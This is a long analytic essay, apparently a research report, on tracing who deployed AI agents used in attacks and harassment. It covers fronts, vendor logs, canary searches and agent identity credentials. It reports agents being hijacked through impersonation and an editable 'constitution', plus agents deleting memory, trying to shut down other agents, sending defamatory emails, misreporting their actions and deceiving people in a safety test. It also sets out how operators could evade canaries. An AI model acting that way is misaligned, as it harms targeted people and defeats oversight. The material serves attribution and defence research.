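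Other companies' reports have similar gaps. The security company Dream reported on an AI-run attack in Taiwan that headlines had tied to Chinese hackers. TechRadar found that the evidence pointed to an operator who worked in mainland Chinese and a target that would interest Beijing, but didn't establish a named group or state direction. Dream had published no indicators and no confirmation from a victim. Dream's summary mentioned installed backdoors, but in its detailed account a login check blocked the attempt. The Hacker News found a smaller inconsistency in Acronis's report, whose summary refers to stolen medical data, while the detailed account of a Taipei patient platform describes the data only as exposed.

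Anthropic says it does share what it knows, though not always with the public. It says it notified affected organisations and the authorities about GTG-1002 and gave information to industry partners. If a vendor published its full evidence, it could teach operators how it had caught them and expose innocent customers whose keys they had stolen. These are reasonable grounds for secrecy, but readers still have to rely on the vendor's word.

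The September 2026 report is better in this respect. It lists server addresses and domains for several groups, which other companies can look for in their own records. A match would confirm that the activity took place, but not who was behind it. Outside sources also support some of the cases. Microsoft had published its own account in July of the hotel Wi-Fi attacks that Anthropic attributes to GTG-20006. The Central African case began with a tip from the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner, whose work independently confirmed the identities of the people involved.

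A vendor that accuses a state could let a few outsiders read its evidence, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face break-in, without publishing anything that helps future attackers.

### The operators nobody describes

Researchers learned about Silent Lynx, BOSSAI, the Unit 42 case and all three of TrendAI's Japanese cases, at least in this detail, by finding an exposed server. The same is true of the criminals in The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026), who targeted an estimated 62 organisations. This sample therefore excludes careful operators almost by definition.

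The distortion could be large. Nobody knows the real figures, but suppose that 100 people attack organisations with agents, ten of them leave a server open, and investigators identify eight of those ten and nobody else. A reader who hears only about the open servers will think that investigators succeed 80 percent of the time, when the true rate is 8 percent.

Vendors' cases also have a selection problem. Guru and colleagues included only accounts for which they had enough detail to classify the person's methods, and Anthropic says the cases in its September report "aren't typical misuse". Both sets leave out anyone Anthropic failed to notice and anyone who used only self-hosted models.

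Still, agents probably do cause some carelessness. They generate more files than a person can keep track of, and the Unit 42 agent exposed its operator on its own. Google also found that fully automated attacks are faster but less stealthy and leave conspicuous traces. Both problems may shrink as models improve and operators learn from these reports. If an operator secured the server, avoided commercial models and wrote the prompts in a language other than their own, the attack would appear in the published record, if at all, as an unexplained break-in.

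## Whether a front could hide who deployed an agent

Nobody has published a confirmed case of a state hiding an AI agent behind a front. GTG-1002, the group that used Claude against about 30 organisations, comes closest. Anthropic attributes it to the Chinese state but reported no invented persona or cover company. In July 2026 agents broke into Taiwanese government systems, and nobody has established who deployed them or for whom. The lack of confirmed cases is poor evidence either way, because nobody would have recognised a successful front.

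The argument that such a front would work has four premises:

1. A sponsor can have an intermediary deploy the agent.
2. The victim's evidence ends at the agent's behaviour.
3. The agent's account and machines lead only to the intermediary.
4. Nothing else (money, people, intelligence or mistakes) connects the intermediary to the sponsor.

If all four are true of the ferry company's case, the neighbouring state stays hidden. But the limits on what the company can see, and on where the account leads, mostly protect the contractor. Even if the company learned his name, the state that paid him would stay hidden as long as nothing else connected the two. Conversely, an informant inside the security service could expose the state while the contractor was still anonymous.

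### Finding someone to run the agent

States already hire intermediaries for hacking done by people. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) recounts that the US Justice Department seized the domains of a scanning platform and a relay network on August 26, 2026. A contractor group that the FBI calls QTFY had built both. The group worked for a Nanjing company whose clients included China's Ministry of State Security and the Chinese army.

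Agents should make it easier for sponsors to find intermediaries. Investigators can match skilled hackers to their earlier operations, but two of the people behind GTG-10007 were undergraduates, so a sponsor could choose somebody with no history. However, an unskilled intermediary may not notice when the agent goes wrong. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* lists three ways operators could lose control of very capable agents: design flaws, adversaries who subvert them, and unforeseen interactions between several agents. A sponsor who hears about the operation only through an intermediary would learn about any of these failures late.

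### What victims and account records reveal

Most victims see very little that could identify who deployed an agent. Chocron and colleagues give the example of a romance-scam agent that talks to hundreds of people, each of whom sees only the persona in the conversation. An agent that probes a company's systems leaves a record of its requests but not of the account behind them.

Some victims and investigators see much more, as Hugging Face did when it recovered some of its attackers' logs, but that may still not be enough. According to CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan*, the security firm Dream discovered the operation through an online archive of nearly 1,400 files. Lee reports that up to eight agents worked for four days, got into at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. Even with the operation's files,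 Dream could not determine which model the agents used.

Tracing the account may not even identify the intermediary. Google has warned that hackers are stealing credentials for AI models and taking over the cloud systems of organisations they have broken into, Cybersecurity Dive reports. An investigator who traces those credentials or systems finds another victim, like the owner of the design studio. *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated*, by the security firm Irregular, describes conditions under which no single provider, customer or agency could reconstruct an operation, because the pattern appears only when they compare records.

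Records can also reveal who is behind an intermediary. Anthropic had GTG-1002's accounts and concluded that a state was behind them. But *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026), a paper on legislative oversight, treats who deployed a system and who ordered the deployment as separate findings, much as Lin does. Under that distinction, proof that the contractor ran the agent would not show that the security service told him to.

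### Money, people, intelligence and mistakes

The last premise is the hardest to believe because it requires that none of many possible leaks occur. The sponsor has to pay the contractor and tell him what it wants, and either step can produce a record or a witness. The contractor can leave a server open, and so can a company he has never dealt with. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) describes how a badly configured database at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, exposed 1.5 million access tokens, tens of thousands of email addresses, and private messages between agents. An operator could have lost his anonymity that way even if his own machines were secure.

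Human involvement also raises the risk of attribution, because someone who steps in to set up servers or restart agents after a shutdown may leave a trace each time. This gives a sponsor a reason to let the agents work alone. But then nobody corrects the agents' mistakes, and those can also expose the sponsor, as the file server exposed the operator in the Unit 42 case.

Exposure can still take years. QTFY operated from May 2018 until June 2026, and its targets included NASA and the US Senate. A sponsor may consider a front successful if it keeps the secret for eight years. The premise is much easier to defend if it is limited to the claim that nothing will connect the intermediary to the sponsor *in time to matter*.

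Csernatoni and Pawlak think that existing attribution methods still work against agents but are becoming harder to apply and more vulnerable to machine-generated false signals. That seems about right for technical evidence, but evidence from payments and informants depends much less on whether a person or a program did the hacking.

### Fewer people, more suppliers

Human fronts have been vulnerable because they rely on people, who can defect, boast in a chat room or be arrested. For example, the US Treasury was able to sanction two alleged members of Cyber Army of Russia Reborn (CARR) by name. An AI agent can't expose a front in these ways.

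Suppose, as an invented example, that each person who knows about an operation has a 2 percent chance each year of exposing it, independently of the others. A front with 20 such people would have a 70 percent chance of exposure within three years, while a front with three would have a 17 percent chance.

But the smaller front needs a capable model, computers to run it on and a way to pay for both. If there is also a 10 percent chance each year that a supplier's records expose the operation, the three-person front's chance of exposure rises to 39 percent, still well below 70 percent. Investigators who seize an agent's server may also find its instructions and notes, whereas an arrested hacker can refuse to talk.

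Suppliers can also refuse to help. According to Acronis, BOSSAI's operator got requests for proof that his work was legal from several commercial models, and lectures on the law from Chinese open models, before he fell back on weaker models. State hackers have accepted the risk of using somebody else's model. GTG-1002 used an American company's product and was exposed as a result. Csernatoni and Pawlak mention PROMPTSTEAL, a data-stealing program that Russia's APT28 (also called Sofacy) used against Ukrainian targets. It sent its queries to an open model through Hugging Face, another American company.

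The supplier problem is much smaller for a state with its own AI industry. Lee argues that the companies behind Chinese models do not report criminal use of them, so attacks that rely on those models are harder to trace. The Taiwanese security firm TeamT5 saw Chinese state-affiliated groups more than double their attacks after they began using DeepSeek and other open models for reconnaissance and malware development. A sponsor with self-hosted models and its own data centre would need no outside supplier. The ferry company's neighbour, if it is a small country, would probably have to rent from one.

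### What silence gains and what it forfeits

Human hackers don't need a public persona either, but agents let a very small team attack many targets without having to explain who is doing it. If the contractor had never invented Open Strait, investigators would have no website to seize and no public posts to compare for style. There would also be no risk of someone announcing an attack too early, as CARR did.

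A spy service loses nothing by staying silent about its espionage, since it wants no audience. But many fronts, including Handala, exist to get a message across. If forty ferry workers received anonymous abuse that never mentioned the disputed route, they might blame an angry customer, and the company would have no reason to change its timetable. The neighbouring state could hope that somebody in government would guess the meaning, but Cormac and Aldrich's historical cases suggest that an unstated message works only when the opponent understands it.

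A sponsor that stays silent also loses its cover story. Open Strait gives reporters a motive and a culprit, however thin. Without it, anyone asking who benefits from frightening ferry workers would first suspect the neighbouring state. Silence is safer for a sponsor when there are many other plausible suspects than when it is in an open dispute.

Agents could also run the persona. On Moltbook, about 17,000 people controlled more than 1.5 million agent accounts, an average of nearly ninety each, so one contractor could invent many supporters for Open Strait. But an investigation would trace them all back to the contractor, whereas NoName057(16)'s volunteers are real people.

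### The claim of accident

A sponsor whose front fails can still admit deploying the agent but claim that it acted by itself and that nobody intended the harm. A sponsor of human hackers can't use this defence, because even if a government says its hackers acted without approval, somebody still meant to break in. Tracing the agent doesn't refute the defence, so it can remain available even if the four-premise argument fails.

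Well-documented events in 2026 made the claim "our agent got out of hand" believable. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* describes how agents hacked into third parties during security tests that summer, most famously in the Hugging Face incident. Stratfor's *AI Agents Demonstrate Unsanctioned Deceptive Activity* (2026) reports that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models also took unsanctioned actions and tried to deceive real people during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute.

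Whoever claims the harm was an accident admits to deploying the agent and will face demands for its records. They also have to give an innocent purpose for the agent. OpenAI had a test to point to, but the contractor would have to explain why his agent held the names and public profiles of forty ferry workers. Repeating the claim makes it less believable. If one in ten organisations that a stray agent might hit is one the sponsor would like to harm, three accidents in a row would all hit such organisations by chance one time in a thousand.

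The contractor can claim that his experiment went wrong, so the security service sponsoring him does not have to make that claim itself. He takes the blame for carelessness, and the service never has to admit that it knows him.

### Four explanations of the same message

Some accidents will be genuine, so investigators need to distinguish between four possible explanations for a harmful act. Each has different legal effects, and someone with access to the agent's files could fake evidence for any of them.

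| Explanation | What happened in the ferry case | Evidence that would support it | How the contractor could fake it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered | The contractor told the agent to frighten staff into resigning | Instructions that name the staff and the aim, dated before the first message | He would have no reason to, though an enemy might |
| Negligent | He told it to win support for the state's claim and never checked its work | Vague or aggressive instructions, no limits, ignored warnings | Give the real order where no log records it |
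| Hijacked by a third party | Somebody else got instructions to the agent | The planted text or messages in an outsider's records, and a change in behaviour afterwards | Plant the text himself |
| Contrary to instructions | He forbade it to contact staff, and it did so anyway | A clear ban dated before the messages, and no outside interference | Add the ban afterwards |

The best evidence on hijacking comes from Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*. They used the OpenClaw software to run six agents, each with an owner, on isolated machines for two weeks, and gave them email accounts and access to the chat service Discord. Twenty researchers then tried to make the agents misbehave.

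Many attempts succeeded without any technical skill. Agents carried out most requests from people other than their owners if the requests did not look obviously harmful, and one handed over a list of 124 emails. One researcher changed his Discord display name to "Chris", the name of the owner of an agent called Ash. In the channel where they had been talking, Ash noticed that the account number had not changed. But in a new private channel, it accepted him as Chris, deleted its own memory files and gave him administrative access.

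Another researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server. Ash's memory file held a link to the document, which the researcher could still edit. He added "holidays" with special rules, and on one of them Ash tried to get other agents to shut down. Ash also removed people from the server because the document listed them as banned, and shared the link with another agent without being told to.

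The case closest to the ferry company's involved a false accusation. A researcher posing as Chris told Ash that a man she had made up was dangerous, and asked it to warn everyone. Ash emailed its whole contact list. The recipients saw a defamatory message from Chris's agent, but Chris had nothing to do with it.

Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures happen, not to measure how often. Several researchers failed to impersonate the owner before one succeeded. The agent also rejected more than 14 variations on fake system commands, and another agent refused to forge an email sender's address. A claim that an agent was hijacked is therefore believable, but it needs specific evidence.

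The study gives less support to a deployer who claims that nobody prompted the agent. People started most of the agents' actions, and the agents usually asked for detailed instructions even when their owners had told them to work independently. But these were early 2026 agents whose scheduling software often failed, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face that July needed far less prompting.

In the impersonation case, the impostor also had Ash delete the records of its conversations, so an owner whose agent really was hijacked might have no proof. A dishonest owner could delete the same files and claim a hijacking. Investigators should therefore look first for records that the deployer can't change, such as Discord's logs, the edit history of a shared document or a vendor's copy of the prompts. Agents' own reports are a poor substitute, since Ash claimed to have deleted a secret email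 that was still in the mailbox.

The MJ Rathbun case shows how far someone can get without such records. On The Shamblog, Shambaugh estimated a 75 percent chance that the agent wrote the article attacking him without its operator's instruction or approval, a 20 percent chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5 percent chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. He noted that long posts appeared too quickly for a person to have written them. The posts also looked machine-written, while the operator's own message had spelling mistakes and used a different type of apostrophe.

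This is strong evidence against a human author, but it does little to separate the other two explanations, because an article written on request would look just as machine-made. The 75 to 20 split between those two rests mainly on the operator's motive, his conduct and his own account. He waited six days to come forward, and he could have sent the agent a message at any time during its 59 hours of activity. On the other hand, the agent apologised and attacked nobody else, which doesn't fit someone who wanted to cause trouble.

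Even if Shambaugh is right that nobody ordered the article, it is hard to tell whether the operator was negligent or the agent disobeyed him. The operator says he usually answered the agent's reports with lines like "you respond, dont ask me", and he left it running for six days after the article appeared, which looks like negligence. But the article arguably broke a blunt rule in the agent's personality file against being obnoxious, which would point to disobedience. It is also unclear whether the operator wrote all the aggressive lines in that file, because the agent could edit it.

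Investigators could test some of these explanations by running the same agent again. If it attacked a critic in most runs, the operator should have seen the risk, whatever he intended. If it never did so in hundreds of runs, a hidden order or outside interference would be more likely. The test would require the same model, the exact files and everything the agent had read beforehand, and outsiders don't have all of these for MJ Rathbun.

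## Tracing an agent through the model vendor's records

MJ Rathbun's operator used models from several providers, which together probably received most of what outsiders would need to run the agent again. A hosted model can only respond to text that reaches the vendor's servers, so those servers normally receive an agent's instructions and the emails and web pages it reads. Outside the operation, only the vendors can link that text to an account.

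But the vendor does not know which sessions to look at. Anthropic describes a Chinese app studio that used Claude in April 2026 to run more than 4,700 invented personas on dating apps, which it advertised as fully human. In two weeks the personas talked to at least 25,000 people. The instructions to the model looked like those of an ordinary role-play app, and no single exchange revealed the deception. Anthropic still caught this very large operation, but a single agent writing to forty ferry workers would be much easier to miss.

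### Why watermarks and fingerprints stop at the model

Vendors can make their models' writing recognisable with a watermark, a statistical pattern that readers don't notice. The usual method divides the model's vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list before each word and makes the model slightly more likely to choose a green one. Software that can reconstruct the lists then counts the green words. If half the vocabulary is green each time, a 200-word email by a human should contain about 100 green words. Fewer than one in 10,000 such emails would contain 130 or more, so an email with 130 almost certainly came from the watermarked model.

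Paraphrasing the email with a second model destroys this pattern. Some newer watermarks hide the pattern in the meaning of the sentences, which makes it harder to remove. Either kind shows at best which model wrote the email, and many customers use the same model. A vendor could in principle give each account its own pattern, but it would have to compare a suspicious email with every account's pattern, and paraphrasing could still remove the pattern.

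A model fingerprint has the same limit. Some fingerprints are signals that developers build into a model's weights, and others are characteristic answers to carefully chosen questions. Open Strait's agent answers emails, so the ferry company could email it such questions and learn that it probably runs on a certain vendor's model. The police would then know which vendor to ask, but the fingerprint would not distinguish the contractor from the model's other users.

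Chocron and colleagues argue that both techniques work in the wrong direction because they start from the model's output, while only the vendor's records identify the account. To find it, the vendor needs something to search for, which has to come from the victim's side. The proposed solution is to plant a canary in something the agent will read, so that it ends up in the vendor's log.

### Inject, request, search, return

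An "authority" runs the protocol on the victim's behalf. It could be a police force, a platform's abuse team or another body that vendors have a formal arrangement with, so that vendors don't have to judge requests from anyone with a grievance. In the ferry case, suppose a police unit gets permission to use one employee's account to answer Open Strait's emails.

1. Inject. The police write a reply that contains the canaries and tell nobody which ones they chose.
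2. Request. They note when the agent read the reply. They then send each vendor the canaries, a narrow time window around that moment, and the number of canaries that must match.
3. Search. Each vendor checks every session that was active in the window, counts how many of the canaries appear in the text the model received, and keeps the sessions that reach the required number.
4. Return. The vendor ranks the matching sessions. It can warn, slow down or suspend the accounts behind them itself, or give the results to the police, who may need a court order for the account details.

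The first step is easy when the agent accepts incoming messages. Otherwise the authority has to guess where the agent will go next and plant canaries there that trigger an alert when read. The guess is easiest if the agent keeps returning to one person, harder if it works through a list of staff or servers, and hardest if it only tends to attack a certain kind of organisation. If the guess is wrong, the alert never goes off, so the canary is wasted but nobody is implicated.

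### Exact strings and shared meanings

A lexical canary is a distinctive string of characters, such as an invented reference code in a customer service email, that the vendor searches for verbatim in its logs. Any passage long enough to be unique within the time window works. So if the vendor still had its logs, even the replies that ferry workers sent before anyone called the police could serve as lexical canaries.

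Ordinary processing can destroy an exact string. A voice agent may mishear a reference code, and an agent with a long history may replace old messages with summaries. An operator who wants to avoid detection can also use a wrapper, a program that paraphrases all incoming text before it reaches the vendor. This removes a lexical canary even if the operator doesn't know which string it is.

A semantic canary is a feature of the content's meaning, style or structure, such as a caller's anxious tone or the layout of a web page. The vendor detects it with a classifier, a small program trained to recognise it. Paraphrasing or translation changes the words but should leave the feature in place. However, many callers are anxious, so one semantic canary is not enough to identify anyone.

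Chocron and colleagues therefore use combinations of features. The authority lists n features that suit the situation, picks k of them at random and writes content that has all k. A session counts as a match if the vendor finds at least m of the k. For example, the police might list 30 features of an email and pick five, so that the employee asks for advice, mentions a relative, apologises, complains about the weather and tells a short story. If m is three, any session where the vendor finds at least three of these is a match.

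The operator may know the whole list and both numbers, since only the choice of five has to stay secret. There are 142,506 ways to choose five features from 30. An operator who wanted to be certain of avoiding a match would have to remove 28 of the 30 features from everything the agent read. Removing 15 of them would work half the time. (Both figures assume that the classifier never makes mistakes.)

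This only works if the features don't look out of place and are about equally common in ordinary content, because an operator could easily remove a few rare ones. They should also be useful to the agent, so that removing them makes it worse at its job. For example, a manipulative agent will manipulate people less effectively if it no longer notices whether they are frightened or grieving.

### Three tests

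The first test used about 200,000 twelve-turn conversations generated by a language model and 30 possible features of writing style. The second used real web pages from Common Crawl, a public archive, to represent an agent that collects information for scams. In the third, an agent tried to break into fifteen deliberately vulnerable websites, each containing a hidden code that proved the break-in had succeeded.

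Lexical canaries worked almost perfectly when nobody tried to remove them. The vendor's search recovered every reference code in the conversations and every random identifier in the responses from the vulnerable websites. On ordinary web pages, where the test was whether the canary reached the model, the eight best canaries got through more than 60 percent of the time even when another model condensed the pages first.

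In the semantic tests, Chocron and colleagues hid five features in each conversation, page or hacking session, then tried two kinds of wrapper. One rephrased everything, while the other had the full list of features and rewrote any it found.

| Setting | Features needed for a match | Recovery with no wrapper | Recovery after rephrasing | Recovery after rewriting known features | False matches on unmarked content |
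|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Hacking sessions | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

Harassment and fraud mostly happen in conversations, where an operator who knows the list can avoid a match about four times in five. Matches are much harder to avoid on web pages because they repeat their purpose in headings, menus and body text, so a wrapper that rewrites one passage may miss the others.

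The web result is weaker than it looks because one unmarked page in ten also matched. Requiring all five features cut false matches to 2.0 percent, but recovery with no wrapper fell to 86.3 percent. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were also longer than the unmarked ones they were compared with, and Chocron and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no tests with marked and unmarked texts of equal length. A longer text gives a classifier more chances to find any feature, so some of the measured recovery may come from length rather than from the canaries. An agent that works for days produces very long sessions, and innocent ones might match far more often than the short unmarked texts in the test did.

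The hacking test was also small. Its false-match rate comes from only 150 sessions, so one more false match would raise it by about 0.7 percentage points.

### What evasion costs the operator

Rewriting the features also damages the content. In conversations with nine hidden features, the wrapper that had the list of features made messages about twice as long and lost 28 percent of the names and 27 percent of the numbers. Losses like these would badly hinder an agent that collects bank details.

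Recovery in this test fell only from 100 to 84.7 percent, so hiding more features seems to help a great deal, though part of the gain probably comes from a lenient threshold. In another test with nine features, a threshold of four already missed 0.6 percent of marked conversations, so a rule that missed none probably used a lower threshold, which would also let in more false matches.

The hacking agent solved 46 percent of its challenges on unmarked pages. With six features hidden in the pages, it solved 39 percent, or 17 percent if the wrapper rewrote them. With seven features, it solved 31 percent, or 9 percent with rewriting. The canaries therefore hindered the agent even without a wrapper, though victims may not mind that. None of these measurements used five features, so they don't show how much of the agent's performance an operator would give up for the drop from 96.4 to 19.2 percent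 in conversations.

An operator can also make the agent ignore any message that might carry canaries. The operator does not know which features the authority picked, so the agent has to ignore everything that shows at least m features from the whole list, which often includes ordinary messages. With nine features and a threshold of six, this rule would discard 84 percent of ordinary conversations. With seven features, it would discard 46 percent of web pages at a threshold of six and 43 percent of hacking sessions at a threshold of seven.

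How much this hinders the operator depends on the operator's aims. A romance scammer would lose most of the victims, and a spy who wants a particular ministry's files has to read the ministry's pages. Open Strait's contractor would lose very little, because he wants to frighten people and doesn't need to read their answers. If an agent never reads anything from its victims, the police have nowhere to put a canary, although the victims may notice that it never replies.

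### A hundred wrong sessions

Even a very low false-match rate produces many false matches when the vendor searches enough sessions. Chocron and colleagues report one strict setting for conversations, with nine features and a threshold of six. Without a wrapper, it recovers 79 percent of marked conversations and falsely matches 0.2 percent of unmarked ones. Suppose the vendor had 50,000 active sessions during the time window, an invented but plausible number. About 100 innocent sessions (0.002 × 50,000) would match, and the agent's own session would match 79 percent of the time. Each match would have less than a 1 percent chance of being the agent's session.

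The police could repeat the trial by sending another reply with a new secret set of features, and the vendor could keep only the accounts that matched both times.

| | After one trial | After two trials |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent matches expected | 100 | 0.2 |
| Chance that the agent is among the matches | 79% | 62% |

After two trials, roughly three in four of the remaining matches would be correct, but the police would miss the agent 38 percent of the time. If the agent ran on another vendor's model, there would be about an 18 percent chance that at least one innocent account remained after both trials. Asking three such vendors would raise that chance to about 45 percent.

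These figures assume that the two trials are independent, meaning that a session that matched once is no more likely than any other to match again. That is probably too optimistic, because a very long session contains many features and could easily match both times. If innocent sessions that matched once had a 10 percent chance of matching again, ten would remain instead of 0.2. But dependence would help the police recover the agent itself. If the same agents tended to match every time, recovery after two trials would stay closer to 79 percent.

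A random reference code has practically no chance of appearing in an innocent session, so the police should try one first, perhaps alongside the semantic features. The code would catch a careless operator. The police would need to rely on the semantic search only if the operator filters what the agent reads, and they should then treat its results as leads. Chocron and colleagues also say that vendors should review matches before acting and set the threshold according to how much harm a false match could do.

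### Where the records run out

When an operator hosts the model, there is no vendor log to search, and the protocol is not meant to cover this case. Chocron and colleagues expect that even malicious operators will mostly keep using vendors, because hosted models are better and easier to run. GTG-1002 did use a vendor, but the researchers' own experiment suggests that modest attacks do not need one. The agent that solved 46 percent of a mostly easy set of hacking challenges ran on Qwen 3.5-9B, which anyone can download and run on one powerful graphics card. An operator who rents the computers will still leave payment records with the company that owns them, but that company has no log of what the agent read.

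If a deployer buys access through a reseller, the vendor's records lead to the reseller. In one of Anthropic's cases, an account was a relay serving more than a dozen unrelated customers, one of whom used it to draft a grant application for research on poxviruses in about an hour. A canary would have led to the relay, and finding the customer would have required the reseller's records. A reseller that relies on false accounts has little reason to keep those records or hand them over.

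The match may even be in the logs of a vendor the operator didn't know they were using. Anthropic says that the Chinese developer Moonshot secretly forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude, almost 300,000 of them in one ten-day period, through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. The customers thought they were using Moonshot's own model, Kimi. If one of them had been running Open Strait, the police would have found their canary in Anthropic's log under an account that Moonshot had obtained, and could easily have blamed Moonshot for the harassment.

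The protocol also depends on vendors being honest and willing to cooperate. The police don't know which vendor the agent uses, so they have to ask all of them. If one refuses, negative answers from the others prove little. A vendor in the sponsoring state might refuse, or agree and then warn the operator. Chocron and colleagues leave dishonest vendors out of scope.

Vendors keep some logs only briefly and never create others. Under "zero data retention" arrangements, a vendor agrees not to store the text that a business customer sends. Anthropic found a research platform that used such a service to hide what its users, many of them virologists, were asking. Semantic searches are especially sensitive to delay because they require either the full text or a record of the model's internal activity, and both may be gone if a victim reports an agent weeks later.

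Longer retention would mean storing more of everybody's conversations. The vendor runs the search internally, and the authority sees nothing from sessions that don't match. Still, each search covers every customer who was active at the time, and in the example above a single search puts about 100 innocent customers under suspicion. A government that vendors accepted as an authority could also misuse the protocol by planting canaries on a dissident website and asking who had sent an agent to read it. The vendor is supposed to reject requests without a legitimate basis, but it could judge them only by the government's description.

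Finally, the account may be in a false name or belong to somebody else, like the design studio's, so the name could be useless to the police. The vendor could still help by suspending the account and preserving the operator's instructions to the agent, but the operator may return. After Anthropic banned the accounts behind the virology platform in May 2026, its operator was back within days, and within weeks was using subscriptions under new identities. Identity checks make this harder, and Anthropic can require them from customers it suspects.

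### The Alibaba accounts

In September 2026 Anthropic claimed to have traced a very large set of fraudulent accounts to operators affiliated with Alibaba, the Chinese technology group. It said the operators had used Claude to help train Alibaba's Qwen models through distillation, which trains one model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to the campaign, which at its peak sent nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts, an average of more than 800 per account.

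The number of accounts is weak evidence of who is behind them. In June, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026), Anthropic had counted 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5. In September it described a first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, which used disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards, and a second pool that took over when Anthropic banned the first. The two counts cover overlapping periods, and outsiders can't tell how much the campaign grew and how much more of it Anthropic recognised. Some accounts in the two pools also carried requests from two other Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so even a correctly identified account did not necessarily belong to a single organisation.

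Anthropic nevertheless attributes the campaign to Alibaba with high confidence, though it does not explain what connected the accounts to Alibaba. The content of the requests may have helped, since Anthropic says that Alibaba also used Claude to develop its internal systems for building models. Engineers who ask a model to work on their employer's software may well reveal who the employer is. In some of the biology cases, researchers also told Claude about their institutions and state funding. But Open Strait's contractor does not need to mention the security service to his agent, and forty email conversations would give the vendor far less to analyse than 151 million exchanges.

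Anthropic had also been collecting information about where requests came from. The Next Web's *Alibaba bans Claude Code after Anthropic is caught tracking Chinese users* (2026) reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had contained undisclosed code since April 2. The code checked for Chinese time zones and for connections through certain Chinese addresses, then signalled the result to Anthropic through tiny changes in punctuation. A Reddit user discovered it on June 30. An Anthropic engineer called it an experiment against unauthorised resellers and distillation, and the company removed it. The code was active for about two of the three months that Anthropic's September figures cover, but Anthropic has not said whether it contributed to the attribution. Like a canary, the code put a hidden signal in the vendor's logs, but the vendor planted it to mark ordinary users, whereas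 a canary is planted on the victim's side to trace an agent that someone has reported.

Anthropic also claims that another Chinese developer, MiniMax, set up a shell company with no obvious connection to it. It says the shell company sold access to American models but not to Chinese ones, even MiniMax's own. Anthropic thinks the purpose was to collect customers' exchanges with American models for training. If the claim is right, a vendor can sometimes identify the organisation behind an intermediary, which is the step that matters most for finding a sponsor. But Anthropic has not published its evidence here either, and it competes with every company it accused.

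Alibaba has said very little in public. It did not immediately respond to Reuters in June, or in September when the agency covered the new figures in *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). It had not answered the Chinese state newspaper Global Times either, according to Chen and Zhang's *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026). The Next Web wrote in July that Alibaba had denied the accusation, but the article did not quote a statement. The company did react to the hidden code. Caixin's *Alibaba Bans Staff From Using Anthropic AI Tools Over Security Concerns* (2026) cites an insider who confirmed that staff had to stop using Claude Code from July 10 because of the risk of a backdoor.

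On September 9, the day before Anthropic published its new figures, China's commerce ministry called American accusations of "industrial-scale" distillation groundless, as Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports. The ministry was responding to announcements by the US government, and it mainly argued that distillation is common and that American companies do it too. Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, made a similar argument to Chen and Zhang in June. Anthropic also accused SenseTime in September. These arguments bear on whether Alibaba would have done anything wrong by distilling Claude, but not on whether the accounts were Alibaba's. Outsiders can't settle that question without the account records or the requests, and Anthropic has published neither.

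## Identity credentials and provenance records for agents

A canary search starts after an agent has done harm, and it fails if the relevant vendor no longer has the logs. Several research groups and standards bodies would rather have agents carry identification, so that a website can find out who is responsible for an agent before dealing with it.

Nearly all of their schemes depend on digital signatures. A signer keeps one key secret and publishes a matching one. Anyone can use the published key to check that a message was signed with the secret key and has not been altered since. Connecting the key to a person or company takes a further step, and the schemes differ mainly in who takes it and how carefully.

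### Identifiers

An identifier may show only that some agent was involved, an option that *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) mentions. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more detailed ID for a single instance of an AI system, roughly one chat session or one running copy of an agent. This ID combines a unique identifier with other information, such as technical documentation, a list of past incidents, and links to the IDs of any agents that started the instance or that it started.

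The links between agents matter when one agent divides its work among others. In an example from Chan and colleagues, a user sets up an agent to make scam calls, and the agent creates several more, possibly through different vendors. The phone company stores each caller's ID with its record of the call. When victims complain, the police follow the links back to the original agent, and the vendor's logs lead them to the user. Chan and colleagues concede that the police might get there anyway by tracing internet addresses, so the ID may only save time. A user can also break the links by copying text from one agent to another by hand.

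The recipient of an ID needs to know that nobody has forged it, altered it or copied it from another agent. Existing cryptography can verify all of this, but it can't establish that the issuer is trustworthy, a question Chan and colleagues leave aside.

An ID of this kind doesn't have to name anyone. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to add a name, called "identity binding", which means checking someone's legal identity and linking it to an agent, much as a registry links a licence plate to a driver. An intermediary could keep the name private and release it when the law requires, as internet providers do with their customers' details.

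### A refund claim, signature by signature

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) describes how a person could give an agent limited authority that strangers can check. For instance, a passenger whose ferry crossing was cancelled could authorize her agent only to claim a refund, and the ferry company could check that authorization.

She first logs in with an OpenID provider, a company such as Google that confirms people's logins to other sites. The provider signs a user ID token, the same kind of record used by an ordinary "sign in with" button. She then registers her agent with the provider, which gives the agent its own token containing an identifier and perhaps notes on what the agent can and can't do. A vendor could handle the registration in the background when she creates the agent.

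Finally, Ines signs a delegation token herself. It contains digital fingerprints of the other two tokens, so nobody can attach it to a different person or agent. It also sets out what the agent may do and until when, which in this case is to claim one refund this week. When the agent arrives at the ferry company's website, the site checks that:

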